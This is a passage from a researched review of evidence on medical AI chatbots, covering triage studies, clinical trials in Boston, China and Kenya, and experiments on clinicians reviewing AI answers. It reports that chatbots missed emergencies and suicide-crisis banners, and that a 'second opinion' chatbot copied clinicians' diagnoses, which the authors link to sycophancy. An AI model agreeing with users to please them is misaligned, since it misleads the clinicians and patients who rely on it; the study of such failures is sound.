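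Across all six conditions, the chatbot underestimated the urgency of 33 of 192 emergencies, or 17%. Neither 17% nor 52% is a good estimate of how often it would fail in practice, because both depend on the few conditions the researchers chose. The kinds of emergency it missed are more informative. It recognised unmistakable emergencies but was less reliable when the danger lay in how the illness was likely to progress. In the asthma case, it identified rising carbon dioxide as an early warning sign, then reassured the patient because they could still speak in full sentences.

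It also made the opposite mistake, advising a doctor's visit in 64.8% of replies about patients who could safely stay at home. The rate was 95% when the case included only symptoms and history, and 34% when it also included test results and examination findings.

The chatbot's stated confidence was almost no help in finding these errors. It averaged 79.3% when the advice was right and 76.1% when it was wrong, and the difference was not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for case difficulty.

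ChatGPT Health is supposed to show a banner with crisis resources when a user describes suicidal thoughts, but it did so in only 41 of 224 replies to such cases. For one patient who had identified a method of suicide, the banner appeared in all 16 replies when the case gave only symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 when the case also included laboratory results. It never appeared for two other patients who had identified a method.

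OpenAI responded that it welcomes independent research, according to The Gentle Light's *ChatGPT Health misses many medical emergencies, study finds*. The referees objected that real patients don't write like the researchers' cases, and that a chatbot limited to a one-letter answer cannot ask a question or say "go now if you get worse". No physicians or telephone nurses took the same test, so the results don't show whether a patient would have received better advice elsewhere. The service also ran on a small model, GPT-5 mini, according to the study's log. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* says the team plans to test updated versions.

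### What newer models have improved

Newer models seem to give less harmful advice. Wu's team revised NOHARM in July 2026 and tested 20 LLMs and four clinical tools. The best system's advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% of cases, compared with about 9% in the first version. Easier marking probably doesn't explain the drop, because the rate for doing nothing rose from 29% to 37%. The clinical tools did better than the general models, which did their best only when prompted for a complete answer. But the worst system's rate of possible severe harm was 24.6%, so a patient's safety still depends heavily on which system they use.

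Omissions remain the main problem, accounting for more than 80% of severe errors in the revised test. Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern with newer models, including GPT-5.6. On the laboratory reports, the ten systems avoided about 95% of the safety-critical errors the researchers listed, weighted by seriousness, but earned only 16% of the marks for recommending next steps. The two results may be connected, since a system that recommends little has few chances to recommend something dangerous.

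Progress on long tasks has been uneven. GPT-5.5 completed far more of the PhysicianBench tasks than GPT-5.4, released a month earlier, and made fewer errors of every type than Claude Opus 4.6. But Claude Opus 4.7 did no better than Opus 4.6. Mass General Brigham reported that newer models generally did better overall in its study of 21 models, with scores from 64% for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 78% for GPT-5 and Grok 4. But the models failed to produce an adequate differential diagnosis more than 80% of the time, according to Medical Economics. This is also an error of omission, and it is dangerous if the missing condition needs urgent treatment.

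There is less reason to think that chatbots' stated confidence has become more useful. The script concordance results come from models from 2025 or earlier, and the ChatGPT Health figures come from a small model, so the strongest current models may do better. Until someone tests them, a doctor or patient should not treat a chatbot's confidence as a reason to skip checking its answer.

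## Results with real patients

Studies of real patients differ greatly in how much they can show. If every patient uses the system, researchers can learn whether it is workable and whether anything goes badly wrong, but not whether the patients would have done as well without it. If reviewers compare the AI's advice with a physician's for the same visit, they can say which they prefer, but not how the patient would have fared with the advice they didn't receive. A randomised trial can show how using the AI affects the outcomes it measures.

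### AMIE in a Boston clinic

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE on people with appointments for new, non-emergency problems at a primary care practice in Boston. Between April and November 2025, 100 patients chatted by text with AMIE up to five days before their visit. AMIE took a history, asked the patient to correct its summary, and listed possible diagnoses to discuss with the clinician, who received the transcript. This version of AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5, a general model, with special instructions but no medical fine-tuning.

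A physician watched every chat live on a shared screen, ready to stop it if the patient was distressed, was at risk of harm, or asked to end it. No chat had to be stopped. According to the preprint, supervisors stepped in three times. One asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, another explained when to seek emergency care, and a third corrected AMIE when it described a past operation as upcoming. *The Lancet* published the peer-reviewed version in October, and Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that supervisors corrected or added to as many as six chats.

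None of the 100 chats had to be stopped, but that does not rule out an uncommon danger. If 3% of AMIE's chats needed stopping, a set of 100 would still have no stops about 5% of the time. These patients were also safer to advise than the people who consult a public chatbot, because clinic staff had already screened out emergencies and the study excluded pregnancy and mental health problems. AMIE never had to send anyone to an emergency department, so its ability to do that with real patients remains untested.

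Eight weeks after the visits, three physicians who had not seen AMIE's output determined the final diagnoses from the records of the 98 patients who kept their appointments. AMIE had included the correct diagnosis among its first seven possibilities in 90% of cases and ranked it first in 56%. In Google's video study, where actors played the patients, AMIE's first diagnosis was correct 91% of the time. The studies used different versions of AMIE and scored its diagnoses differently, but the lower score is unsurprising because real patients don't follow a script and many complaints clear up before anyone establishes the cause.

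The 90% may also be slightly too high. For 52 patients in Boston, no test confirmed the diagnosis, so the final diagnosis depended heavily on the judgement of a clinician who might already have read AMIE's list. AMIE did somewhat better on these patients than on those with confirmed diagnoses, although the difference was not statistically significant. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a systematic review, raises the same objection to a study of 102,059 virtual visits, in which clinicians chose a diagnosis from the AI's list 84.2% of the time. They could see the list, so the figure measures agreement and may overstate accuracy.

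Three physicians then compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with the clinicians' for each patient, without being told which were which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of the plans, but they rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and more cost-effective. The blinding was imperfect, since the raters guessed the source in 84% of cases and were right in 59%, or about 70% of their guesses.

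The clinicians had much more information than AMIE, which had only what the patient typed. They could read the medical record, examine the patient, hear the patient's voice and use AMIE's interview. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam think this extra information and the clinicians' experience of working in that clinic explain the difference in practicality and cost. A system without earlier results can rule out fewer possibilities and has to propose more tests. If the woman with high calcium had a recent hormone result in her record, for example, her doctor could use it, while AMIE would probably suggest ordering the test. The study therefore can't show whether AMIE would have planned as well as the clinicians with the same information. The clinicians were also a mixed group, with trainees due to see 26 of the 100 patients and nurse practitioners 12.

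AMIE's confidence rose during the chats but was unrelated to whether its diagnosis was right, much as with ChatGPT Health. Fewer than half of the patients thought AMIE seemed honest and trustworthy or would keep their information confidential, though their attitudes towards AI in general improved after they used it.

Google announced the *Lancet* publication under the title *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026). The interviews give some support for this. Clinicians said that patients arrived with their thoughts organized, which left more time for discussion. But every patient used AMIE, so the study had no ordinary visits for comparison, and Google said in its March summary that the study could not support quantitative claims about effectiveness.

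### The AI's advice and the physician's in virtual urgent care

In *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations*, Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues (2025) studied 461 visits in June and July 2024 to an online clinic run with Cedars-Sinai, a hospital system in Los Angeles. Patients answered about 25 questions in a chat, and software from the company K Health suggested a diagnosis, prescriptions, tests and referrals. A physician then saw the patient by video. The software combined several models trained on health records with rules based on clinical guidelines, and was not an LLM.

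Physician reviewers rated the AI's recommendations as optimal in 77.1% of visits and the treating physicians' decisions as optimal in 67.1%. They rated 2.8% of the AI's recommendations and 4.6% of the physicians' decisions as potentially harmful, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI and the physician received the same rating in about two-thirds of visits.

Urinary symptoms accounted for about a fifth of the visits but nearly two-thirds of the AI's net advantage over the physicians. The software was good at following guidelines. For example, it recommended a urine culture for someone with repeated infections when the physician had prescribed an antibiotic without ordering one. It also caught some warning signs that physicians missed, such as eye pain in a contact lens wearer. The physicians were better when a patient's account changed between the questionnaire and the video call,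 or when they could see the problem. They also sent fewer people to the emergency department unnecessarily.

The reviewers knew which recommendations came from the AI because the two formats looked different. This is a serious weakness because K Health paid for the study and its employees helped with the reviewing. Reviewers who expected the software to do well could have favored it in close cases. There were many of these, since more than half of the visits in which the AI and the physician differed needed a third reviewer.

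The comparison also left out 133 visits, about a fifth of those with complete records, in which the software withheld its advice because it could not determine whether the patient needed emergency care. Withholding advice in such cases is sensible, and a more useful way to express doubt than AMIE's confidence, but it means that the 77.1% applies only to the easier visits. The researchers did not know whether the physicians had looked at the suggestions, which they had to scroll down to see, or how the patients fared afterwards.

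### Shorter consultations in China

Randomisation removes much of this uncertainty. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, randomly assigned 2,069 patients at two hospitals in western China to three groups. Some used a chatbot called PreA on their own before seeing a specialist, some used it with help from staff, and the rest went straight to the specialist. PreA, which ran on a small OpenAI model, asked patients about their symptoms for three or four minutes and wrote a report with possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The trial involved 111 specialists in 24 fields.

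Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who had used PreA without help from staff and 4.41 minutes for those who had not used it, a reduction of 28.7%. Specialists also spent about 15 seconds reading each report, so their total time fell by closer to 24%. Patients who used PreA rated the ease of communicating with the specialist at 3.99 out of 5, compared with 3.44 for those who did not. Help from staff made no significant difference, which suggests that most of these patients could use the chatbot on their own.

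Specialists scored PreA's reports 3.69 out of 5 for helping to coordinate care, and the control group's reports 1.73. This difference is less impressive than it looks because the control reports contained only the patient's age and sex, so almost any medical history would have scored higher. The patients also knew whether they had used a chatbot, which could have affected their own ratings but is less likely to have affected the length of consultations.

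It is unclear whether PreA improved anyone's treatment. The researchers could not reliably distinguish specialists' notes on patients who had used it from their notes on patients who had not. They take this as a sign that specialists did not simply copy the AI, but it also means the notes provide no evidence that the reports led to better diagnoses or treatment. A hospital where patients queue for a four-minute appointment has good reason to want shorter ones, but the researchers did not follow the patients' health.

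In a separate experiment with simulated patients, Tao's team fine-tuned PreA on 515 recorded consultations from Chinese clinics, and experts' average score for its diagnoses fell from 4.67 to 2.47 out of 5. The tuned model gave no diagnosis in 30% of cases where one was needed, and it copied the doctors' brusque tone. Fine-tuning on real consultations can therefore teach a model the shortcuts that overworked doctors take as well as their medical knowledge.

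### Insulin doses from a smart speaker

A smaller trial measured an outcome closer to patients' health. In *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management*, Nayak, Vakili and colleagues (2023) gave smart speakers to 32 adults with type 2 diabetes who needed to start or adjust a daily dose of insulin. Half reported their blood sugar and insulin use to the speaker each day and received instructions on what dose to take next. The other half used the speaker only for reminders, and their clinicians adjusted their doses as usual.

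After eight weeks, 13 of the 16 people whose doses the speaker adjusted had their blood sugar under control, compared with four of the 16 in the other group. The first group took a median of 15 days to reach the best dose, while most of the second group did not reach it during the trial. Neither group had a severe episode of low blood sugar.

This is a large benefit, even allowing for the small numbers, but it came from software that followed fixed rules from medical guidelines, not from generative AI. Each patient's clinician chose the starting dose, the target and the instructions for changing the dose. Nayak's team writes that the technology was not designed to decide doses independently. The trial is therefore poor support for the *JAMA* essay's claim that generative AI manages chronic disease at least as well as physicians.

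The speaker's advantage was that it was available every day. It adjusted each person's dose about seven times in eight weeks, while clinicians made fewer than two adjustments. A nurse with the same rules and time for a daily telephone call might have done as well. A trial described in *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a systematic review, is consistent with this explanation. It compared an AI system that tailored insulin doses for people with type 1 diabetes with an ordinary dose calculator that was just as available. The AI brought no improvement in blood sugar, and patients accepted 78.7% of its mealtime recommendations, compared with 93.5% of the calculator's.

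### Treatment failure in Kenya

The best evidence on whether an LLM improves patients' health comes from a trial reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, which *Nature Medicine* published on 26 June 2026. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and do much of the work that doctors do in richer countries, treated the patients. The researchers randomly gave 52 of the 103 officers a tool based on GPT-4o. It read the record as the officer typed and displayed a green, yellow or red signal, with advice if it found a problem. The officer could ignore the signal and the advice.

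The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient returned with the same symptoms, needed unplanned care elsewhere or suffered harm, such as a missed diagnosis or death. A panel of physicians judged each possible failure without knowing whether the officer had used AI. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the other group.

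| Outcome | Adjusted odds ratio, AI v no AI | 95% confidence interval | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 0.77 | 0.55 to 1.08 | No |
| Death or hospital admission | 0.77 | 0.30 to 1.94 | No |
| Appropriate diagnosis in the record | 1.74 | 1.28 to 2.36 | Yes |
| Appropriate treatment plan in the record | 1.71 | 1.25 to 2.34 | Yes |
| Comprehensive notes | 1.68 | 1.24 to 2.27 | Yes |
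| Correct use of antibiotics for fever | 0.86 | 0.48 to 1.55 | No |

An odds ratio of 0.77 means that the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, which seems to contradict the raw percentages. The ratio adjusts for differences between clinics and between officers, and the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other, while another had 90 and 585. In a hypothetical example, treatment at clinic A fails for 3% of 1,000 patients with AI and 4% of 400 without it. At clinic B, it fails for 1% of 400 patients with AI and 1.3% of 1,000 without it. AI has the lower failure rate at both clinics, but the combined rate is 2.4% with AI and 2.1% without it, because most of the AI patients are at the clinic with the higher failure rate.

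The adjusted result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, which makes a large benefit unlikely but doesn't rule out a modest one. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%, which is a large effect to expect from an advice tool. If AI prevented a quarter of failures, groups of this size would have about 93 failures without it and 70 with it. Chance alone produces a gap of 25 or more in about 1 in 20 such trials, so a true gap of 23 would often go undetected, even before allowing for differences between officers. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions might take more than 100,000 patients.

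The two-week limit would also hide some benefits. Most of the patients had infections, many of which get better whatever the clinician does. If the tool prompted an officer to investigate high calcium in a woman with a kidney stone, the benefit might be preventing a second stone months or years later. Better treatment of high blood pressure takes even longer to prevent a stroke.

The improvements in the records are harder to interpret. A panel reviewed 2,000 visits and judged the diagnoses, treatment plans and notes to be better in the AI group. Better decisions might eventually benefit patients, although Ranji pointed out in response to the *JAMA* essay that a better process does not guarantee a better outcome. Officers could also copy the tool's suggestions into the record, so some of the improvement may be in the writing. The trial found no significant difference in how officers used antibiotics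 for fever or malaria drugs, or in how they dealt with high blood pressure and malnutrition. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, more than the four cents it cost to run the model.

The trial tested clinicians using AI, so its result is little evidence of how AI would perform alone. The panel also examined 1,000 of the most serious (red) alerts and rated the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92%. Officers followed it fully in only 19.5% of cases and partly in 57.3%. Even good advice can't improve care much if people often disregard it. But 4% of the alerts were unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, and an AI working alone would have acted on those too.

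The clinics belonged to a private network that already audited its care, so they had less room to improve than a poorly supported rural clinic might. GPT-4o is also far behind current models. A stronger model might give better advice, but getting busy people to follow that advice would still be difficult.

### People using chatbots on their own

Many people consult a chatbot without a clinician. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested how well this works with 1,298 British adults between August and October 2024. The participants were not ill, but imagined being the patient in written scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache. They chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they suspected. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever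 they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or the National Health Service website.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. Participants without an assigned chatbot chose the right action about as often as those using the models, and were significantly better at naming a relevant condition.

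The transcripts make it possible to trace where the information went missing.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Named one while talking to a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

On average, about 26 percentage points of the drop occurred before the chatbot had named a relevant condition. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 participants left important details out of their first message, and only seven of them added symptoms later. The chatbots were also at fault. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed on the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

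An even larger loss, at least 34 points, came between the chatbot's replies and the participant's final answer. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Of the conditions participants put in their answers, 38.7% were relevant, barely better than if they had picked from the chatbot's suggestions at random. The woman with high calcium would face the same problem if a chatbot told her that her symptoms might be due to dehydration, her antacids or an overactive parathyroid gland, because she would have no good way of recognising the right one.

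Existing tests did not predict these failures. In several scenarios, a model scored above 80% on related examination questions, while fewer than 20% of the people using it gave the right answer. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with an LLM that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people, and did poorly on different scenarios than real people did. This calls for caution about results from simulated patients, including MIRA's.

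The participants had less at stake than sick people, who might describe their symptoms more carefully or panic and leave more out. The models tested are also more than two years old, and newer ones may ask better questions that draw out more of the relevant symptoms. AMIE interviews patients thoroughly and checks its summary with them, and its results in Boston suggest that good questioning can recover much of what people forget to mention. But AMIE's patients all had an appointment with a clinician, so none had to decide alone which of its suggestions to believe.

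There is little other evidence about what people do with a chatbot's advice. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a scoping review, found 16 studies on preventing illness or supporting recovery, 11 of which rated the chatbot's answers. The few results from participants were mixed. A study of a small exercise programme reported better health, but correcting false beliefs about vaccines sometimes backfired among people with stronger pseudoscientific beliefs.

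Basing advice on the patient's own record can make it easier to use. *Effects of a Personalized Retrieval-Augmented Generation Chatbot on Information Needs* (Hwang and Lee, 2026) reports a trial of this in November with 45 dialysis patients in South Korea. Some used a GPT-4o chatbot that searched medical sources and took account of their clinical measurements, some used one that searched the same sources without using the measurements, and the rest had ordinary care. After four weeks, patients with the personalised chatbot reported fewer unmet needs for information about diet and medicines than those with the general one, but not significantly fewer than those with no chatbot. The sizes of these differences imply that patients with the general chatbot did slightly worse than those with none, though with 14 patients per group this could easily be chance. Hwang and Lee want to follow patients'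 long-term health in a larger trial with 50 to 55 people per group. That would be enough to confirm a difference of this size in patients' ratings, but probably far too few to detect a change in hospital admissions or deaths.

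## Whether a supervising clinician improves AI care

In the Kenyan trial, clinical officers often ignored the AI's good advice, but they could also have stopped its few unsafe alerts. Supervision improves accuracy only if clinicians correct more of the AI's answers than they make wrong.

### A simple model of review

Emanuel's example of an AI that is right 99.9% of the time follows from a general rule. Suppose an AI gives the right answer with probability *p*. A clinician reviews every answer, corrects a wrong one with probability *c*, and overturns a right one with probability *f*. Their joint accuracy is

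*p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*c*

The first term is the share of right answers that survive the review, and the second is the share of wrong answers that the clinician corrects. Review therefore helps only if *c*/*f* is greater than *p*/(1 − *p*).

For example, a clinician who corrects 40% of the AI's wrong answers and overturns 5% of its right ones has a *c*/*f* of 8. If the AI is right in 80 of 100 cases, the clinician corrects eight of its 20 wrong answers and overturns four of its 80 right ones, which raises accuracy to 84%. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the same clinician lowers accuracy to 92.25%, because there are fewer wrong answers to correct and more right ones to overturn. This clinician raises accuracy only when the AI is right less than about 89% of the time.

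In the model, as in Emanuel's arithmetic, all errors count as equally harmful. In 1,000 cases with the 95%-accurate AI, the clinician would correct 20 wrong answers and change about 48 right ones to wrong. The review would still be worthwhile if the errors it removed were, on average, more than about 2.4 times as harmful as those it introduced.

The model also leaves out where a correction comes from. Suppose a chatbot tells the woman with high calcium that she probably has an overactive parathyroid gland. A doctor who can see a low hormone result in her record, or who knows about her antacids, can correct the chatbot without being better at diagnosis. Finally, *c* and *f* may change. Reviewers may learn when to trust an AI or lose the skill to check it, and a better AI's mistakes are probably harder to spot.

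### Physicians with a chatbot to consult

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 American physicians to diagnose written cases using either their usual references alone or those references plus GPT-4. The physicians had an hour for up to six unpublished cases, and earned marks for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, the final diagnosis and the next steps. The median score was 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it. The estimated difference was 2 points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

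The physicians may never have seen the answers that scored 92%, so their lower score doesn't show that they ignored good advice. The researchers had refined their instructions to GPT-4 over several rounds, while the physicians wrote their own, and 14 of the 50 had used such a model only once or not at all. The gap between 76% and 92% therefore reflects both failing to get a good answer out of the chatbot and failing to accept one. The score for GPT-4 alone also came from only three attempts at the six cases, and its estimated lead over physicians working without it ranged from 2 to 30 points. Goh and colleagues warn that the result doesn't justify diagnosis without a physician, since clinicians had selected and summarised the facts.

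Many of the same researchers ran the trial of management decisions, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, and got a different result. The 92 physicians averaged 35.7% without GPT-4 and 43.0% with it, while GPT-4 alone averaged 43.7%. Physicians with GPT-4 therefore did about as well as GPT-4 alone. But there were only 25 sets of answers from GPT-4 alone, so the true difference could have been anywhere from 7 points in the physicians' favour to 9 points against them.

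Some of the physicians' gain came from writing more, and it shrank from 6.5 points to 3.7 when the researchers adjusted for answer length. The marking also gave credit for good decisions but deducted nothing for bad ones, so a physician who copied a harmful suggestion along with three useful ones would have gained marks. A separate check was somewhat reassuring. Raters thought that 7.7% of the answers written with GPT-4 could lead to severe harm, compared with 7.5% of those written without it.

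Physicians may have gained more here than in the diagnostic trial because the task was different. They can add GPT-4's suggestions to a management plan without giving up any of their own, but accepting its final diagnosis often means admitting that their initial diagnosis was wrong.

### Physicians who saw the AI's answer

Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) recruited 97 physicians, three-quarters of them kidney specialists, for *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*. Those in the AI group diagnosed a complex written case, saw a prepared suggestion from GPT-5, and could then revise their answer. Because the suggestion was prepared, the results did not depend on the physicians' ability to get a good answer out of the chatbot. The correct diagnosis was among the top three in 57.5% of their final answers, compared with 37.2% for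 physicians without AI and 77.1% for GPT-5 alone.

Physicians were wrong at first in 178 responses where GPT-5 was right. They corrected only 85 of these, or 48%, although they could see the right diagnosis. Of 69 answers that were right at first, only one became wrong after an incorrect suggestion. The 69 apparently include cases in which GPT-5 was also right, so the figure doesn't show how often physicians resisted bad advice when they received it.

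The AI group was right only 25.4% of the time before seeing the AI's suggestions, compared with 37.2% for the group without AI. Perhaps physicians put less effort into a first answer when they know they can revise it. The benefit of having the AI was therefore about 20 percentage points, measured against the group without AI, rather than the 32 points by which the AI group improved on its first answers.

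Chanda, Wies and colleagues counted both kinds of mistake in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (August 2026). Forty-six physicians who treat skin disease each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, they saw the choice made by CORA, a system that ran on the open-weight model Llama-4 Scout and quoted passages from guidelines and a textbook. They judged whether the passages supported CORA's choice, then kept or changed their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

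The published counts contain enough detail to work out every quantity in the simple model of review.

| Physician's final answer | CORA was right (644 decisions) | CORA was wrong (92 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 577 | 31 |
| Wrong | 67 | 61 |

CORA was right in 87.5% of the decisions. The physicians avoided 34% of its mistakes but rejected 10% of its right answers, so *c*/*f* was about 3.2. Their review would have helped only if that ratio had exceeded 7. Accepting all of CORA's answers would have been about 5 percentage points more accurate. If the physicians behaved the same way with other systems, their review would help only when the AI was right less than about 76% of the time.

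In 61 decisions, a physician started with a wrong answer and didn't adopt CORA's right one. This reduced accuracy more than false reliance, the error the paper's title stresses, in which a physician gives up a right answer after seeing a wrong one from CORA. False reliance occurred in 17 of the 48 decisions where it was possible. If physicians had kept all 48 right answers, their accuracy would have reached only 84.9%, still below CORA's.

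The quoted passages affected both kinds of mistake. When physicians thought at least one passage supported CORA, they adopted its correct advice 76.9% of the time, compared with 34% when they saw no support. But when CORA's advice was wrong, physicians who saw support kept their own correct answer in only eight of 23 decisions, compared with 23 of 25 when they saw none. A passage about the right disease and drug can look like evidence for an answer without establishing it. These numbers are small, and physicians whom CORA had already persuaded may have judged its sources more generously, so the passages may not have caused the whole difference.

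Every physician in the study used CORA, so some of the improvement may have come from simply thinking again. The study also included only questions for which CORA's search had found enough evidence, so its advice was probably better than it would be in a clinic.

### Separate opinions first

Physicians using an LLM did worse than the LLM alone in Goh's diagnostic trial and in a 2025 study by McDuff and colleagues, *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested whether a more structured way of working would help. They gave 70 clinicians the same six cases Goh's team had used and a version of GPT-4 instructed to collaborate.

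In one group, clinicians first answered using their usual references, then pasted the case and their answers into the chatbot. The chatbot was instructed to analyse the case independently, list where its opinion and the clinician's agreed and differed, and criticise both. In the other group, clinicians saw the AI's analysis before giving their own, so only clinicians in the first group were asked to reason separately from the AI.

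Clinicians averaged 75% with ordinary references, 82% when the AI gave a second opinion and 85% when it gave its opinion first. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from either group that used it. The order did not significantly affect the overall score, but clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first did better on the final diagnosis and next steps. When the AI gave a second opinion, scores on those parts rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

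The improvement was much larger than in Goh's trial, but the structured discussion may not explain all of it. Pasting in the whole case ensured that the model had every fact. The clinicians were also more used to chatbots, as 39% used generative AI at least weekly, compared with 16% in Goh's trial. The 75% was the average of the second-opinion group's own first answers, so their rise to 82% includes any benefit of looking at the case again.

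The two opinions were also less separate than the researchers intended. In a sample of cases where the chatbot had seen the clinician's three diagnoses, its supposedly independent list contained all three 48% of the time. When it had not seen them, its list contained all three of a clinician's diagnoses for the same case only 3% of the time. The preprint *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) links this to sycophancy, the tendency of LLMs to agree with the user. A second opinion that copies the first can't correct its mistakes, but software could prevent the copying by withholding the clinician's answer until the model had finished its own.

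### Whether people make a better AI worse

The table lists the results of these experiments. The last column shows how much of the gap between unaided clinicians and the AI closed when clinicians had the AI's help.

| Experiment | Without AI | With AI | AI alone | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| *GPT-4 assistance*, management | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% | 91% |
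| Everett and colleagues, AI second | 75% | 82% | 87% | 58% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI first | 75% | 85% | 87% | 83% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% | 51% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% | 71% |

Clinicians scored higher with AI than without it in every row, though the gain in the first row could easily be due to chance. They did not outscore the AI in any row. If a hospital's clinicians now work without AI, giving it to them would therefore probably improve accuracy on such cases, and using the AI's answers directly might improve it more.

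*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the meta-analysis of 106 experiments on which the *JAMA* essay relies, found the same pattern far beyond medicine. It measures differences in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of the two working alone by 0.23. Where the AI was better than the people, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54, but where the people were better, it did better than the people alone by 0.46.

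One set of experiments in the review used the same design for different tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%. At identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, human review would be least useful in the situation the *JAMA* essay predicts, where the AI is clearly the better diagnostician.

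Reviews confined to medicine are broadly consistent with this. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, analysed 52 clinical studies and found that AI can improve clinicians' performance, but that the combination rarely outperforms both the clinician alone and the AI alone. Clinicians gained more when they considered the case and the AI's output together. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, also found that clinicians with an LLM did not consistently outperform the LLM alone.

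This evidence supports a limited version of the *JAMA* essay's third premise. When an AI is clearly more accurate than clinicians on a written case, having a clinician review its answer usually doesn't improve accuracy and often reduces it. The evidence doesn't support the strong version, that human involvement will always make a superior AI worse. The results in Vaccaro's review varied widely, and the experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, before most research on LLMs. Many participants were students or online workers with no expertise in the task.

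People can also help even when they are less accurate than the AI. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of written cases in which groups of several people and several AIs were the most accurate, because people and AIs tend to make different mistakes. No single person in such a group decides whether to accept the AI's diagnosis, so although the finding is a good reason to seek human opinions, it is a poor argument for giving a lone clinician the final say.

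Most of the experiments gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in Vaccaro's review and found that participants received the right answer after each case in only ten. With this feedback, the person and the AI together beat the better of the two alone by an estimated 0.12 standard deviations, but without it they fell short by an estimated 0.17. Explanations of the AI's advice seemed to help only people who also received feedback. The evidence is tentative, because the range of uncertainty around the difference just includes zero and no experiment assigned feedback at random. Doctors also rarely learn the right answer as quickly as these participants did. The woman's doctor might wait months for her to see a surgeon, and would never find out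 if she moved to another clinic.

These trials are also limited because everyone in them worked from the same written facts. In Google's Boston study, the clinicians knew more about the patients than AMIE did, which may be why their plans were more practical. A supervisor with information that the AI lacks could have a much higher *c* than the physicians who reviewed CORA. But this advantage would shrink if the AI could read the record too, and a nurse could supply some of the missing facts. Needing someone to collect information doesn't mean that person should be able to overrule the AI.

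People working with AI may also do better on writing tasks. *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* reports a study of explanations about end-of-life care in intensive care. Health professionals rated an estimated 85.4% of physician-revised AI drafts highly for medical validity, compared with 64.6% of explanations by physicians alone and 53.3% by AI alone. The AI alone was not better than the physicians, so this result doesn't contradict the third premise, but it shows that a combination can do better than either alone. Vaccaro's team also found that combinations of people and AI had better results when creating content than when choosing between options.

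### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Reviewers make two opposite errors. Automation bias leads them to accept wrong answers, which lowers *c*, and algorithm aversion leads them to reject right ones, which raises *f*. The physicians who reviewed CORA often made both errors.

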